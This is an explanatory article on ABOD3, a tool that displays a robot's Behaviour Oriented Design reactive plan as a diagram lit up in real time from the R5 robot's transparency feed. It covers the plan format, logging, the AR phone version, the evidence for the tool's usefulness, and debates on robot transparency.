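# ABOD3: Andreas Theodorou's tool for watching a robot's reactive plan as it runs

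## The plans that ABOD3 displays

ABOD3 is a program for writing and inspecting the plans that control certain robots and computer-game characters. It draws a plan as a branching diagram and lights up each part as the robot's software uses it. Andreas Theodorou wrote it in Java at the University of Bath to replace an older plan editor, ABODE.

At a workshop in Sheffield in April 2016, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson recommended a picture of the robot's plan whose elements blink as the robot calls them, but named no program that did this (*Why is my robot behaving like that?*, 2016). By July a very early version of ABOD3 was running, and Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson used it to show a robot's plan to volunteers (*What Does the Robot Think?*, 2016). Theodorou described the program for a demonstration in Vienna in December 2016, in proceedings published the next year (*ABOD3*, 2017). The journal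 article *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, May 2017) still presented the editor as work in progress.

### Behaviours, and the plan that chooses among them

The plans come from Behaviour Oriented Design (BOD), Joanna Bryson's method for building robots and other agents that have several conflicting goals. BOD divides the agent's software into a behaviour library and a reactive plan. The library is a set of modules in ordinary program code. Each module contains the code for doing something, such as turning towards a clear path, and any memory this requires. The reactive plan is a fixed, hand-written hierarchy of priorities and conditions. A program called the planner re-checks the plan several times a second to choose the next action. Bryson writes in *The Behavior-Oriented Design of Modular Agent Intelligence*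 that the behaviours determine how an agent acts and the plans largely determine when.

Shakey, the best-known robot of an older school, sensed the world, built a model of it, planned from the model and only then moved. Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2016), in *Instinct*, object that the world can change before such a robot finishes these steps, and that a robot cannot fully model a place before moving through it. Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1990s used no such model and reacted directly to their sensors. This made them quick, but they could not stick to a goal or carry out a long sequence of actions. BOD keeps the quick reactions and puts the goals and sequences into a plan that a person writes beforehand.

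The planner does no searching of its own, so a designer has to think of every priority and condition. This is convenient for a tool like ABOD3, because the plan already exists as a finite tree with a name on every part. Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019), in *Robots That Make Sense*, credit the plan's fixed hierarchy with making it easy to draw and audit. Because the plan is separate from the behaviour modules, a drawing of it shows only the calls to those modules and not the computation inside them, which may be substantial, as in a mapping routine.

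### From the root of a plan to its leaves

BOD's original plan format and planner is POSH (Parallel-rooted, Ordered Slip-stack Hierarchical action selection). The robot in the ABOD3 experiments runs Instinct, a descendant of POSH. Rob Wortham designed Instinct as a small C++ planner for low-power microcontrollers, and it also reports its own activity. The notation below follows the journal version of *Instinct* (Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson, 2019).

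At the root sits the Drive Collection, DC = [g, D₀, …, Dᵢ], where each D is a Drive, one of the robot's top-level goals. The planner starts here on every plan cycle, meaning every pass through the plan, and the root never finishes. Bryson's toy example is an animal that avoids anything looming, failing that attends to loud noises, failing that forages if it is hungry, and otherwise lounges around. (The Instinct papers do not define g. In the POSH file format, which Bryson and Drugowitsch (2008), in *POSH Action Selection*, set out, the corresponding position holds an optional goal, and in the newer version of the format a goal that the designer leaves out counts as never reached.)

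A Drive is a tuple, D = [π, ρ, α, A, v]:

- π is the Drive's priority.
- ρ is its releaser, the set of sensor conditions that must hold before the Drive may run.
- α is the plan element directly below it, which can be a Competence, an Action Pattern or a single Action.
- A is the link back to the Drive Collection.
- v is the execution frequency. It limits how often the Drive may run, so that an urgent Drive need not take every cycle.

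Most of the structure below a Drive consists of Competences. A Competence is a small reactive plan, C = [c₀, …, cⱼ], and each of its elements is a tuple, [π, ρ, α, η]. Here π is the element's priority, ρ is its precondition, α is its child (the part of the plan that runs if the precondition holds), and η is the maximum number of retries. Once the child has failed that many times, the planner ignores it for the rest of the cycle.

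A Competence ranks its elements by priority, not by their order in time. Bryson illustrates this with a hungry monkey. The top element is the goal, being full. Below it comes eating a banana if the monkey has a peeled one, then peeling a banana if it has an unpeeled one, then getting a banana. Under this plan, a monkey with no banana gets one, peels it and eats it, while a monkey that is handed a peeled banana eats it at once. The retry limit prevents an endless loop if a larger monkey keeps taking the banana after it is peeled. The Competence fails if none of its elements can run, or if one runs and fails (presumably after using up its retries).

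An Action Pattern, AP = [α₀, …, αₖ], is a simpler structure, a list of Actions that the planner runs in a fixed order with no sensor checks in between. Wortham and colleagues give the example of an agent that always shouts and raises its hand on touching something hot. A check between the shout and the movement would not be useful, so omitting it saves time. Theodorou describes a looser version in Instinct, where the elements of an Action Pattern have priorities and can lead to a Competence or another Action Pattern.

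Actions are the leaves of the plan. Each one calls code in the behaviour library, and Instinct lets the plan pass a number with the call, such as the angle of a turn. The Action then returns success, failure or "in progress". A turn can last much longer than a plan cycle, so the Action starts the turn and keeps returning "in progress" until it is complete. Meanwhile the planner continues to cycle, and a more urgent Drive can interrupt the turn.

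### One Drive at a time

In each cycle, the planner selects only the highest-priority Drive whose releaser holds and runs the elements below it. Selection is necessary because the robot has one body, which cannot back away from a wall and drive towards a patch of heat at the same time. Bryson attributes the whole need for action selection to this kind of competition for resources. Modules that do not compete can run in parallel.

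Bryson and Drugowitsch point out that an agent responding only to its surroundings could dither between goals, so a running POSH plan also records which subtask the agent was pursuing. When an interrupted Drive regains attention, it returns to that subtask, or to the top of its own subtree if the subtask has ended. Several Drives can therefore be partway through their work at once, even though the robot acts on only one at a time.

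Instinct uses stored IDs to resume a plan where it left off. Every Drive, Competence and Action Pattern has a field for a Runtime Element ID, which starts empty. When the planner first releases a Drive, it searches down the tree until an Action runs or an element fails. If the Action is still in progress, the planner stores the IDs of the last successful steps; if the Action has succeeded, it stores the ID of the next step instead. On the Drive's next cycle, the planner follows the IDs back to that point, checks that the releasers along the way still hold, and continues. A failed action or check clears the ID. This avoids a full search of the tree on every cycle and keeps the robot on its task. Bryson's first version of POSH had a form of this mechanism, but later versions did not fully implement it.

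Instinct also lets priorities change while the robot runs. Wortham and colleagues give the example of a recharging Drive with a medium priority. When the battery is at 50%, recharging takes precedence only over less important Drives. If more important Drives keep the robot busy until the battery falls to 10%, recharging has to become the top priority. These changes affect only the ranking of the Drives, so the plan's hierarchy stays as the designer wrote it.

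Another addition, hysteresis, deals with noisy sensors. A reading that hovers around a threshold would otherwise switch a releaser on and off continually, so the planner leaves a margin between the value that switches it on and the value that switches it off. This margin prolongs a behaviour once it has begun. Instinct allows a different margin when a higher-priority Drive has interrupted and the planner is checking the sense again.

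Finally, a designer can give several elements of a Competence the same priority to form a group with no fixed order. Every member of the group must succeed in an AND Competence, while one success is enough in an OR Competence, where the planner can try several members before it finds one that works. All the groups within one Competence must be of the same kind. Behaviour trees, a related technique from the games industry, already offered this sort of logic, which the original POSH could not easily express.

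### R5 and its six Drives

The ABOD3 experiments use R5, a low-cost tracked robot that Wortham built around an Arduino microcontroller board and named after its Rover 5 chassis. It has infrared distance sensors at its corners and a moving head with an ultrasonic rangefinder and a passive infrared sensor, which responds to body heat. It also measures the distance it has travelled and the current its motors draw, and it signals to people with a multicoloured headlight. The board has 8 kilobytes of working memory, enough for a plan of up to 255 elements.

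R5's job is to search a space for humans, as a robot might after a building collapse or in a commercial cold store. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, list its six Drives from the highest priority down:

| Drive | Releaser | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | An obstacle is close, and the robot is not busy confirming the presence of a human | Shuts down for a fixed interval to save the battery |
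| Protect Motors | The motor current reaches a threshold, for instance on a steep slope or when the robot jams | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving and its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | The robot has moved a certain distance since it last confirmed a human, an obstacle lies within a certain distance ahead, and the heat sensor responds | Moves and shows coloured lights, to get the person to walk about in front of the sensor |
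| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up infrared light reflected from a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little, then turns by a fixed angle towards the clearer side |
| Roam | The robot is not sleeping | Drives around, steering and adjusting its speed by what the ultrasonic scan detects |

Sleep heads the list, but its priority starts very low and climbs steadily until the Drive has run to completion, so at first the other Drives outrank it. The obstacle condition is there for safety, because people could trip over a robot asleep in the middle of an open floor. Moving So Look ranks high because the robot must always scan while moving, but it does not block the Drives below it, since its releaser stops holding as soon as the head begins to scan. Roam's releaser, by contrast, nearly always holds, and only its low priority keeps it from blocking the other Drives.

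A person standing next to R5 cannot see its plan. When the robot stands still, it may be asleep, it may have paused to scan before moving on, or it may be jammed and need someone to free it. A sleeping R5 has its lights off and a jammed one signals, but these signs help only someone who already knows what they mean. When the experimenters asked viewers of a video why the robot stopped every so often, only one person thought of sleep. Movement is no easier to interpret, because a turn away from a wall can come from either Roam or Emergency Avoid.

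The Sleep Drive lights up on ABOD3's diagram whenever the robot is motionless with its lights off. This is possible because action selection continues even while the robot appears to be stuck, as Rotsidis and colleagues note. The diagram is also useful to experts. Wortham and colleagues, who wrote R5's plan themselves, report that they often could not tell why the plan had gone wrong just by watching the robot.

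### What the 2017 paper means by transparency

In the 2017 article, Theodorou and colleagues define transparency as an "always-available mechanism able to report a system's behaviour, reliability, senses, and goals". The April 2016 workshop version had "always-on" instead. The later wording fits better with the rest of the definition, which lets the user ask what the robot can do, what its goals are and how far it has got with them, what it senses, how reliable it is, and whether anything unexpected has happened. The answers must be accurate and understandable to a human. Since a robot can make decisions faster than a person can tell them apart, the answers have to leave out some detail.

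They arrived at this after reviewing narrower readings of the word. One comes from the Principles of Robotics, which a group convened by two British research councils drafted in 2010. The principles are usually named after one of those councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The fourth principle, formally published in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017), forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". Its commentary suggests that an owner might look the robot up in a register. Theodorou and colleagues object that online technical documentation would then be enough, even though users would have to find, read and understand it, and some could not. Bryson co-wrote both texts, and Theodorou and colleagues present their definition as a development of the principle.

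A second definition equates transparency with reporting reliability. The article cites a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people given feedback about an automated system's failures became better at judging when to rely on it. It accepts the finding but calls the definition partial because it covers only exceptional circumstances. That objection seems weak, because the article also cites a recommendation that operators of military robots have constant access to reliability measurements. A better objection is that even an up-to-date reliability figure does not show what the robot is doing or why.

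In the remaining interpretation, the robot alerts its user when it behaves unexpectedly, as in a 2006 experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds. The objection is stronger here because the robot gives an alert only if it detects its own misbehaviour, which is not guaranteed, so the user has exchanged one black box for another. Theodorou and colleagues grant that a machine can often detect that something is wrong without being able to diagnose it, and that such a warning has some value.

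None of these would show whether R5 is sleeping at a given moment. Its manual could list the Sleep Drive, but not when it is running. A reliability score would not show this either, and no alarm would sound, because the plan prescribes sleeping beside an obstacle. A live display of the plan shows whether Sleep is running, but it does not meet the whole of the 2017 definition. The article describes ABOD3 as showing plan elements, sense information and progress towards goals, and mentions no measure of reliability.

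## From the robot to the screen

ABOD3 can light up R5's Sleep Drive only if the robot reports that Sleep is running. Instinct therefore sends out a transparency feed, which Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, describes as a "real-time trace of internal processing and state". The feed travels over WiFi from the robot to a computer, where ABOD3 displays it as changes in brightness on the plan diagram.

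### What the robot reports

The planner produces the feed through callbacks, which are functions that it calls whenever a certain kind of event occurs in the plan. Instinct has six:

- Execution: the planner runs an element.
- Success: the element has done its work.
- Failure: the element could not do its work.
- Error: something has gone wrong. (The Instinct papers do not say how this differs from a failure. Failures are routine in a reactive plan, so an error is presumably a fault in the plan or the program.)
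- In-Progress: the element has started but not finished.
- Sense: the planner checks a sensor on behalf of an element.

When Instinct runs on a desktop computer, controlling simulated robots in a grid world, the callbacks write these reports to a separate log file for each robot. On R5, they write them as lines of text to a network connection. Wortham and colleagues explain that the robot's clock is used to mark the feed with the start time of the experiment, and that each event includes the number of milliseconds since then.

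The messages identify plan elements by number because R5 has too little memory to store their names. Its 8 kilobytes have to hold the plan and the program's other working data. A name like "Emergency Avoid" takes 15 bytes, so 255 names of that length would fill almost half of the memory, whereas a numeric ID takes one byte. The one-byte ID also limits a plan to 255 elements, since a byte can hold 256 different values and one of them presumably has to mean "no element". On a desktop computer, a designer can raise the limit to 65,535 by changing one definition in the code to widen the ID.

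Wortham and colleagues also saved memory by packing yes-or-no values into single bits and moving fixed text, such as error messages, into the board's larger program memory. Each element of a Competence stores that Competence's ID, so the Competence doesn't keep a list of its elements. The planner searches for the matching elements as it runs, which took negligible time in their tests. The release notes to Instinct's published code (Wortham, 2016) list a later addition that stores names next to the IDs, which would suit machines with more memory.

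### Turning numbers back into names

The Instinct Server, a Java program on a laptop, receives the feed, replaces each ID with the element's name and saves the result to disk. The names come from the designer's drawing of the plan. Instinct's designers drew R5's plan in Dia, a free diagram program, and wrote a short script that converts such drawings into Instinct's compact format. The script gives every element an ID and exports the names in the same file. The server uses these names, but the planner ignores them.

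When the robot first connects, the server sends it the plan and settings for how much each element should report. The designer can send both again at any time while the robot is running, so they can, without reprogramming the board, change a priority or turn off reports from a part of the plan that sends too many.

R5 could sustain 20 plan cycles a second with every element reporting every kind of event, and up to 40 with less reporting. This slowdown matters little in practice, because the experiments generally ran at 8 cycles a second, and at that rate the link can comfortably carry full reporting. Wortham and colleagues expect a rate below the maximum to be enough for controlling a robot, and a lower rate leaves less data to process afterwards.

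ABOD3 can read the saved log after a run or display the feed live. The live feed may bypass the Instinct Server, since Theodorou describes a network server built into ABOD3 that Instinct can connect to. ABOD3 also reads Instinct's plan files, which would let it match the incoming IDs to elements on the diagram.

### Flashing, glowing and fading

Each element of the diagram flashes when the planner calls it, and glows more brightly the more often the planner has called it recently. Once the calls stop, the element dims to its original appearance over an interval that the user sets.

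The rules condense a stream of calls that is too fast to read as text. Theodorou and colleagues estimate that an agent with a reactive plan may make thousands of calls a minute to its plan elements. R5, which runs 8 cycles a second, would make 2,400 a minute if each cycle involved five calls. Some of these events are also very short. Moving So Look, the Drive that starts the head scanning, may need only one cycle, so a viewer could easily miss it without the gradual fade.

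The fading elements form a trail back through the recent calls, which Theodorou calls "abstracted backtracking". Some information is lost because brightness depends on both the number of calls and how long ago they stopped. An element that the planner called many times a few seconds ago could look the same as one it just called once. Anyone who needs the exact order has to check the log.

Brightness is better for revealing persistent conflicts. Rotsidis and colleagues give the example of race conditions, a common fault in which parts of a system keep triggering each other and interfere with or cancel each other's work. The elements involved would all stay bright on the diagram while the robot made no progress.

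ABOD3 also displays sense information and progress towards a goal. It can lay out the tree automatically, and the user can then move elements, zoom and save the arrangement in a separate file. The user can also hide individual elements, whole subtrees or the debugging information so that a large plan fits on one monitor. Hiding a subtree also removes its detail from the live display, so if everything below the Drives is hidden, a viewer can see that Emergency Avoid is active but not whether the robot is reversing or turning.

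For recorded runs, ABOD3 can play a video of the robot alongside the diagram. It uses the timestamps in the log to match each event to the right moment in the video, so Emergency Avoid lights up as the robot backs away from the wall. In 2017 Theodorou and colleagues still planned to add a fast-forward function for recorded logs and, for live runs, breakpoints, which are places in a program where a developer chooses to pause execution.

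### A rebuilt editor

Steve Gray and Simon Jones wrote the older editor, ABODE. Theodorou rewrote it completely to make the code easier to maintain and expand. He used Java and JavaFX, a Java toolkit for windows and graphics, so that the program would run on different operating systems.

Other developers can extend ABOD3 through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are functions that other code can call. One API lets a planner supply debugging information in real time, another lets developers add support for more plan formats, and a third lets them add new views of the plan. By 2019 ABOD3 could read plans for POSH, Instinct and a further variant, UN-POSH. The colour scheme is in a CSS file, the kind of style sheet web pages use, so changing it requires no Java programming.

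### R5 meets an obstacle

Suppose R5 has been roaming for a minute when a corner sensor detects a nearby box. Its head is already scanning, its motor current is normal, there is no heat source ahead, and the priority of Sleep is still low. Emergency Avoid therefore outranks every other Drive that could run. The planner completes 8 cycles a second, or one every 125 milliseconds.

The message format, timings and Action names below are made up for illustration. The robot might send "60125 E 31", which the Instinct Server would turn into "60125 Execution Emergency Avoid".

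| Milliseconds since start | Plausible messages | What the diagram shows |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | Execution: Roam. In-Progress: Drive Forward | Roam and Drive Forward flash, and both glow brightly after many calls |
| 60,125 | Sense: Corner Infrared, obstacle. Execution: Emergency Avoid. Execution: Reverse. In-Progress: Reverse | Emergency Avoid and Reverse flash, and Roam begins to dim |
| 60,250 to 60,875 | In-Progress: Reverse, once a cycle | Emergency Avoid and Reverse grow brighter |
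| 61,000 | Success: Reverse | Reverse flashes for the last time |
| 61,125 | Execution: Turn Left. In-Progress: Turn Left | Turn Left flashes, and Reverse begins to dim |
| 61,250 to 61,875 | In-Progress: Turn Left, once a cycle | Turn Left grows brighter |
| 62,000 | Success: Turn Left. Success: Emergency Avoid | Both flash for the last time |
| 62,125 | Sense: Corner Infrared, clear. Execution: Roam. In-Progress: Drive Forward | Roam and Drive Forward flash again, and Emergency Avoid begins to dim |

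The table leaves out the Sense messages that the planner would produce in every cycle as it checks the releasers of the Drives ranked above Emergency Avoid. It also leaves out a Competence that would probably sit between the Drive and its two Actions, since Instinct's designers did not intend Action Patterns to contain Actions that take a long time. The example assumes that the corner sensor detects the box until the turn is complete. If the reading dropped as soon as the robot backed away, the releaser could stop holding and the planner would abandon the turn, unless the hysteresis margin kept the Drive going.

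Suppose the user has set the fade to 5 seconds, or 40 cycles. The ABOD3 papers give no formula for brightness, so this example assumes that elements dim at an even rate. The whole manoeuvre takes 16 cycles, so Roam still has more than half of its glow when it resumes. A viewer who looks up from the robot 64 seconds into the run would find Roam bright, Turn Left at 60% of its earlier glow and Reverse at 40%. The planner called both Actions eight times, so the difference in brightness comes only from how long ago it last called each one, and the viewer can infer that the robot backed up before it turned.

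The long fade might mislead a newcomer into thinking that the robot is doing two things at once, because Roam and Emergency Avoid are both lit for almost 5 seconds after the manoeuvre. The planner runs only one Drive at a time. A fade of 1 second, or 8 cycles, would make the overlap much shorter, but a viewer watching the robot would be more likely to miss the change on the screen.

### The phone version

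ABOD3 needs a computer and a monitor near the robot. Rotsidis and colleagues considered running it on robots that have their own screens, such as SoftBank's Pepper, but each type of robot would have needed a custom version, and robots without a screen would have gained nothing. In 2019 they presented ABOD3-AR, an Android app that shows the plan next to the robot in the phone's camera view. AR stands for augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a live view of the world. Because Android apps can use Java, the team was able to reuse code from the desktop program. The app supported only Instinct.

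R5 sends its feed to the Instinct Server as before. The server restores the names, filters out low-level information and passes the rest on to the phones. Several people can connect at once. They do not have to be on the same network as the server, although being on the same network reduces the delay.

The app also needs the robot's position in the picture. The user stretches a yellow box over the robot, and the app replaces the box with a point at its centre and attaches the plan there. It then follows the robot by searching only part of the image, which saves computing power.

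Rotsidis and colleagues compared two trackers from BoofCV, an image-processing library for Java. Track-Learning-Detect uses every appearance of the object so far and learns to correct its errors, but it used so much memory that the app crashed on older phones. They chose the Circulant Matrices tracker, which stores only one description of the target and searches for it close to its last position. This tracker was robust in informal tests in their laboratory. It treats the target as a rectangle of fixed size, so it is probably best suited to a viewer who stays at about the same distance from the robot.

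BoofCV's version of this tracker did not work with colour images. The app therefore converts each frame to greyscale for tracking, gets the coordinates of the centre, and draws the plan over the original colour frame. It keeps the camera at 640 by 480 pixels to speed up tracking.

The desktop program shows the full plan until the user hides parts of it. A phone has little room, so ABOD3-AR starts with the Drives, listed by priority with their priority numbers, and lights them up and dims them in the same way. Tapping an element opens its subtree and hides the other elements at its level. Technical users can also display the incoming data as text, but the server has already filtered it, so they see less than the robot's full output.

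### What the display leaves out

Theodorou's 2019 doctoral thesis, *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, describes ABOD3 and ABOD3-AR as tools for visualising information about "action-selection mechanisms". The tools do not show what happens inside the behaviour modules, so what a viewer can learn depends on how the designer divided the robot's software between the plan and the behaviour library.

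R5 turns towards the clearer side. If the plan has separate Actions for turning left and right, each with its own sensor condition, the diagram can show the choice and the reading behind it. If the designer instead wrote a single Turn Action and left the behaviour module to compare the sensors, the robot would move in the same way, but the diagram would show only that it turned.

The status messages are similarly coarse. An Action that is stuck and one that is merely slow can both keep returning "in progress", so their elements on the diagram would glow alike. The feed is also no more accurate than the robot's sensors. R5 detects people by their heat, a method that Wortham and colleagues admit is not very accurate and that an animal can also trigger. If a dog walked past, Detect Human would light up, correctly showing what the robot was doing even though no person was there.

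More fundamentally, ABOD3 needs an explicit plan to draw. Its interfaces for planners and plan formats are meant for the BOD family, in which a person has already divided the robot's decisions into named elements. ABOD3 could still work with some kinds of learning. Swen Gaudl, one of Instinct's designers, used genetic programming, which improves programs by a process resembling natural selection, to partly automate the refining of plans in a computer game. A plan improved this way is still a tree of elements, so ABOD3 could draw it if it were in a supported format, although the elements' names might be less helpful.

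A neural network trained to control a robot may have no plan tree. Its decisions come from calculations over a large set of numbers, and nothing in them need correspond to a Drive or a releaser. A developer could write a program that sorted the network's activity into labelled categories and sent these to ABOD3 as if they were plan elements. The accuracy of the display would then depend on how well the categories matched the network's workings. This problem does not arise with Instinct, because ABOD3 shows the same elements that the planner uses to choose the robot's next action.

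## What developers and lay users are meant to get from it

ABOD3 is for people who write robots' plans and for people who live or work near the robots. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (2016), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson wrote that they were initially most interested in helping the robot's designer, because robots with complex plans are very hard to design and debug. They thought the same information might also help non-specialists.

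### Editing and debugging in one program

The older editor, ABODE, let a designer draw a POSH plan instead of typing it in POSH's Lisp-like notation. Theodorou and colleagues credit it with limiting the designer's mistakes to the logic of the plan, such as a badly chosen priority, by preventing syntax errors such as a misplaced bracket.

Such mistakes took a long time to fix. The designer had to save the plan, import it into the planner, run the agent, work out what had happened, usually from log files, and then return to ABODE to correct the drawing. A complex agent could need many rounds. If a designer accidentally gave Roam a higher priority than Emergency Avoid, the drawing would look like any other plan. The designer would discover the mistake only after the robot had driven into a wall and the log showed only calls to Roam.

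Bryson's web page on BOD, last modified in November 2013, listed real-time debugging as something ABODE should support. ABOD3 was the attempt to provide it. The designer edits the tree and then watches the same tree light up as the agent runs. ABOD3 can write Instinct's plan format directly, and Instinct accepts a new plan while the robot is running. In the example above, the designer would see Roam lit and Emergency Avoid dark, swap their priorities on the diagram and try again.

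Theodorou and colleagues compare ABOD3 to an integrated development environment (IDE), a program in which developers write, run and debug code. An IDE lets a developer follow code as it runs and pause it at chosen points. They want a robot's developer to be able to see which actions the agent is selecting, why, and how it moves from one to the next. They also complain that existing tools treat an AI designer's work as generic code and are hard for non-programmers to learn. ABOD3 covers only the plan, though, so someone still has to write and debug the behaviour modules as ordinary code.

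The comparison with an IDE also depends on breakpoints, which ABOD3 did not have in 2017. If a breakpoint froze R5's planner while the robot was reversing, the motors might keep turning, and any people nearby would keep moving. Game developers can pause the whole game, so breakpoints would probably be more useful to them than to roboticists.

### The evidence from developers

The clearest account of live debugging on R5 involves the raw trace rather than ABOD3. Wortham and colleagues designed and debugged a plan for the robot within a week. During this work, R5 sometimes hit an obstacle it should have avoided, and they could not easily reproduce the failure. When it happened again, they watched the robot and the real-time trace together and quickly found the cause, an interaction between two Drives. They credit the data from the Instinct Server. They drew the plan in Dia, and their article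 describes the new version of ABODE as still in development. The case is good evidence that the transparency feed helps developers debug, but it can't show that ABOD3's diagram is a better way to read the feed than text.

They do not name the two Drives. R5's priority list suggests one way such a fault could arise, because Detect Human moves the robot and ranks above Emergency Avoid. If a person stood behind a low box, both releasers might hold at once, and the robot could drive into the box while trying to confirm that it had detected a person. The fault would be hard to reproduce because it would happen only with the heat source and the obstacle in the right places. To an onlooker, the robot would seem to have failed to sense the box, but the trace would show that the planner was running Detect Human instead of Emergency Avoid.

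The evidence for ABOD3 itself is thinner. Theodorou and colleagues report that a pre-alpha version "confirmed its usefulness" in debugging the robot's plan, but they do not describe a fault it helped find or estimate the time it saved. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Robot transparency*, claim that graphical design and live output together make robots more transparent to their designers, but the significant improvements in their abstract come from studies of users. Both claims also come from people who built the planner, the robot or the editor, and who already knew the plan before they watched it run in ABOD3.

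In his 2019 thesis, Theodorou reports that students taking an AI module used ABOD3 and gained a better understanding of both the AI paradigms they were taught and the behaviour of their own agents. He calls these results "indicative", and the abstract gives no class size, scores or comparison group. Students should understand more by the end of a module anyway, so without a comparison it is hard to know how much ABOD3 contributed. Better understanding also may not mean faster debugging. A more direct test of debugging would give two groups the same faulty plan, one with ABOD3 and the other with only the log, and compare how long they took to find the fault.

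### Unfinished features and availability

Besides breakpoints and fast-forward, Theodorou and colleagues planned in 2017 to add views for editing particular types of plan element, and to hold a public alpha test with experienced and inexperienced AI developers. Theodorou's demonstration paper lists much the same plans, but with a public beta test instead of an alpha. It is unclear whether any of this happened. The abstract of the 2019 thesis presents ABOD3 as a working tool and mentions none of these additions. The "alpha testers" in the demonstration paper were the team behind the R5 experiments, including Theodorou himself.

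ABOD3 does not appear to have a public code repository, so outsiders can't easily check these claims or build on the program. Code for the older editor is easier to obtain. *ABODEstar*, by a programmer with the username suegy, is a successor to ABODE that is still in beta and produces plans for two versions of POSH. It is separate from Theodorou's rewrite.

### How much to show, and to whom

Lay users need to know when to rely on a robot. Theodorou and colleagues imagine an elderly patient who is too afraid of a care robot to use it and so misses treatment. A patient who trusts the robot too much might keep using it after it breaks down. Wortham and colleagues' 2016 workshop paper describes a study in an American hospital where nursing staff kept wondering whether the robots were supposed to act as they did, and sometimes mistook correct behaviour for errors.

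According to the 2017 article, developers should decide which information is relevant to a user, how far to condense it and how to present it. On relevance, the article cites a field study by Tullio and colleagues, in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered information from technical inputs such as sensors, although they could grasp basic ideas of machine learning. Developers still need sensor readings to calibrate the robot, so ABOD3 makes the debugging information something users can hide. But a sensor reading is often the reason that one Drive replaces another, so someone who sees only the names of the Drives knows what R5 is doing but may have to guess why.

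Condensing the information is meant to prevent overload. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that some users could see a simple completion bar instead of the robot's current actions, or Drives and Competences without the Actions below them. Others may want one part of the plan in detail and an overview of the rest. ABOD3's collapsible subtrees suit both groups. An engineer working on obstacle avoidance could leave Emergency Avoid open and close everything else.

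The article also recommends preset configurations for different groups of users, but the version of ABOD3 it describes has only adjustable settings. Someone who understands the plan would therefore have to set up the display for a lay user. The phone version comes closer to a preset because it shows only the Drives when it opens.

Theodorou and colleagues expect the right level of detail to depend on at least three factors:

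| Factor | An overview is better for | More detail is better for | What ABOD3 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Non-specialists | Developers | Subtrees and debugging information that the user can hide |
| Type of robot | A group of robots, which the display could treat as one entity with average values | A single robot | A detailed view of one agent's plan, with no group average in the published descriptions |
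| Purpose | A receptionist or personal assistant | A military robot with a professional operator | A simplified live view, or a full log with video |

The factors can conflict. A swarm of small military robots would need an overview because of its size and full detail because of the danger. The article leaves the developer to decide when each is appropriate, and it presents the scheme as a hypothesis that needs testing.

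Theodorou and colleagues knew of no study comparing visual and audio presentation. They preferred visuals because sound alone could hardly convey the planner's calls as fast as they happened, and they expected less technical users to find the diagram easy to follow. A developer could also select one element and trace back through the calls and sensor readings that activated it, which ABOD3's fading trail and sense display are meant to support.

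The argument against sound applies to a robot that announces every call, but a robot could speak only when it changes to a different Drive. *Robot transparency*, published a few months later, reports that both graphical and spoken output significantly improved users' understanding. The advantage of a diagram may then be that it can hold more detail, which matters more to a developer than to a passer-by.

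### Companionship, security and privacy

Transparency could make some robots less useful. In their 2016 workshop paper, Wortham and colleagues consider a robot that keeps a patient company while discreetly monitoring their health. They suggest that people feel companionship partly because they believe the robot has a mind and purposes. A companion flatters us by seeming to have chosen us for its own reasons. If a display reveals that the robot has no such reasons, the patient may benefit less from its company.

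Wortham and colleagues also note that having a television on in the corner of the room can be a kind of company, even though everyone knows it has no mind. They hypothesised that a robot could likewise be both transparent and emotionally engaging, and planned trials in a setting such as a retirement home to test whether transparency makes people feel more or less bonded to a robot. In his 2019 thesis, Theodorou was still proposing research into how a robot's behaviour and appearance affect its utility.

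The 2017 article replies mainly with an ethical argument, that a companion robot that works better because its user misunderstands it is exploiting the user's feelings, which the Principles of Robotics forbid. This answers the question of whether to build such a robot, but not whether a transparent one would be equally comforting. The article leaves the trade-off open and asks developers to keep it in mind. It adds that a robot's body can raise the same problem, since users may prefer a humanoid or animal-like shape that hides the machinery. ABOD3 leaves the body unchanged because it displays the explanation on a separate screen.

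The security risk arises because a robot can report what it senses and does only if that information is retrievable. Hackers might then steal it, or companies and governments might use it to profile people. R5's log, for example, would record when the robot thought it had found a human. The link to R5 also carries commands to the robot, including changes to its plan, so an intruder might be able to send commands as well as read the data.

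Theodorou and colleagues respond that secrecy is poor protection, and that a live view of a robot's goals and actions could help people trace an attack as it happens. They also want developers to secure the data and tell users clearly what data the robot collects and how that data is used. The argument for a live view is less convincing for the attack they have in mind, in which someone hacks an autonomous weapon's vision system so that it targets its own side. The weapon's plan would run normally on false information. An operator might notice a target in the wrong place, but the plan diagram alone would look the same as in a correct attack.

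### Behaviour-tree tools in 2026

Many robot developers now use behaviour trees, which resemble BOD's plans. A signal called a tick passes down the tree at a fixed frequency, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or "running", which is much like Instinct's "in progress". For *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026), Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues spent three months introducing behaviour trees to a team at a Swedish automotive manufacturer, then surveyed 34 practitioners from industry and academia.

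BehaviorTree.CPP was the most popular software library, used by 79.4% of the respondents. It comes with Groot, a graphical program that can edit a tree and monitor it while it runs, the combination Theodorou wanted from ABOD3. The company's team chose the library because of Groot. Their previous tool also had a graphical interface at one time, but the interface became obsolete as the rest of the tool changed. The second most popular library, py_trees, has a poorly maintained viewer that can display trees but not edit them. *AutoAPMS Studio*, a web application by students in Darmstadt, lets developers display, edit and deploy behaviour trees from a browser.

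*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026) presents BETR-GUI, an editor in which an AI assistant suggests improvements to the user's tree. The user can then test the tree in a simulator, and pause the simulation or advance it by one tick. Each node's border is green for success, red for failure, yellow for running or grey if the tick did not reach it. Unlike ABOD3's brightness, these colours distinguish a failed action from a slow one. However, ABOD3's fading shows the last few seconds of activity as well as the current moment.

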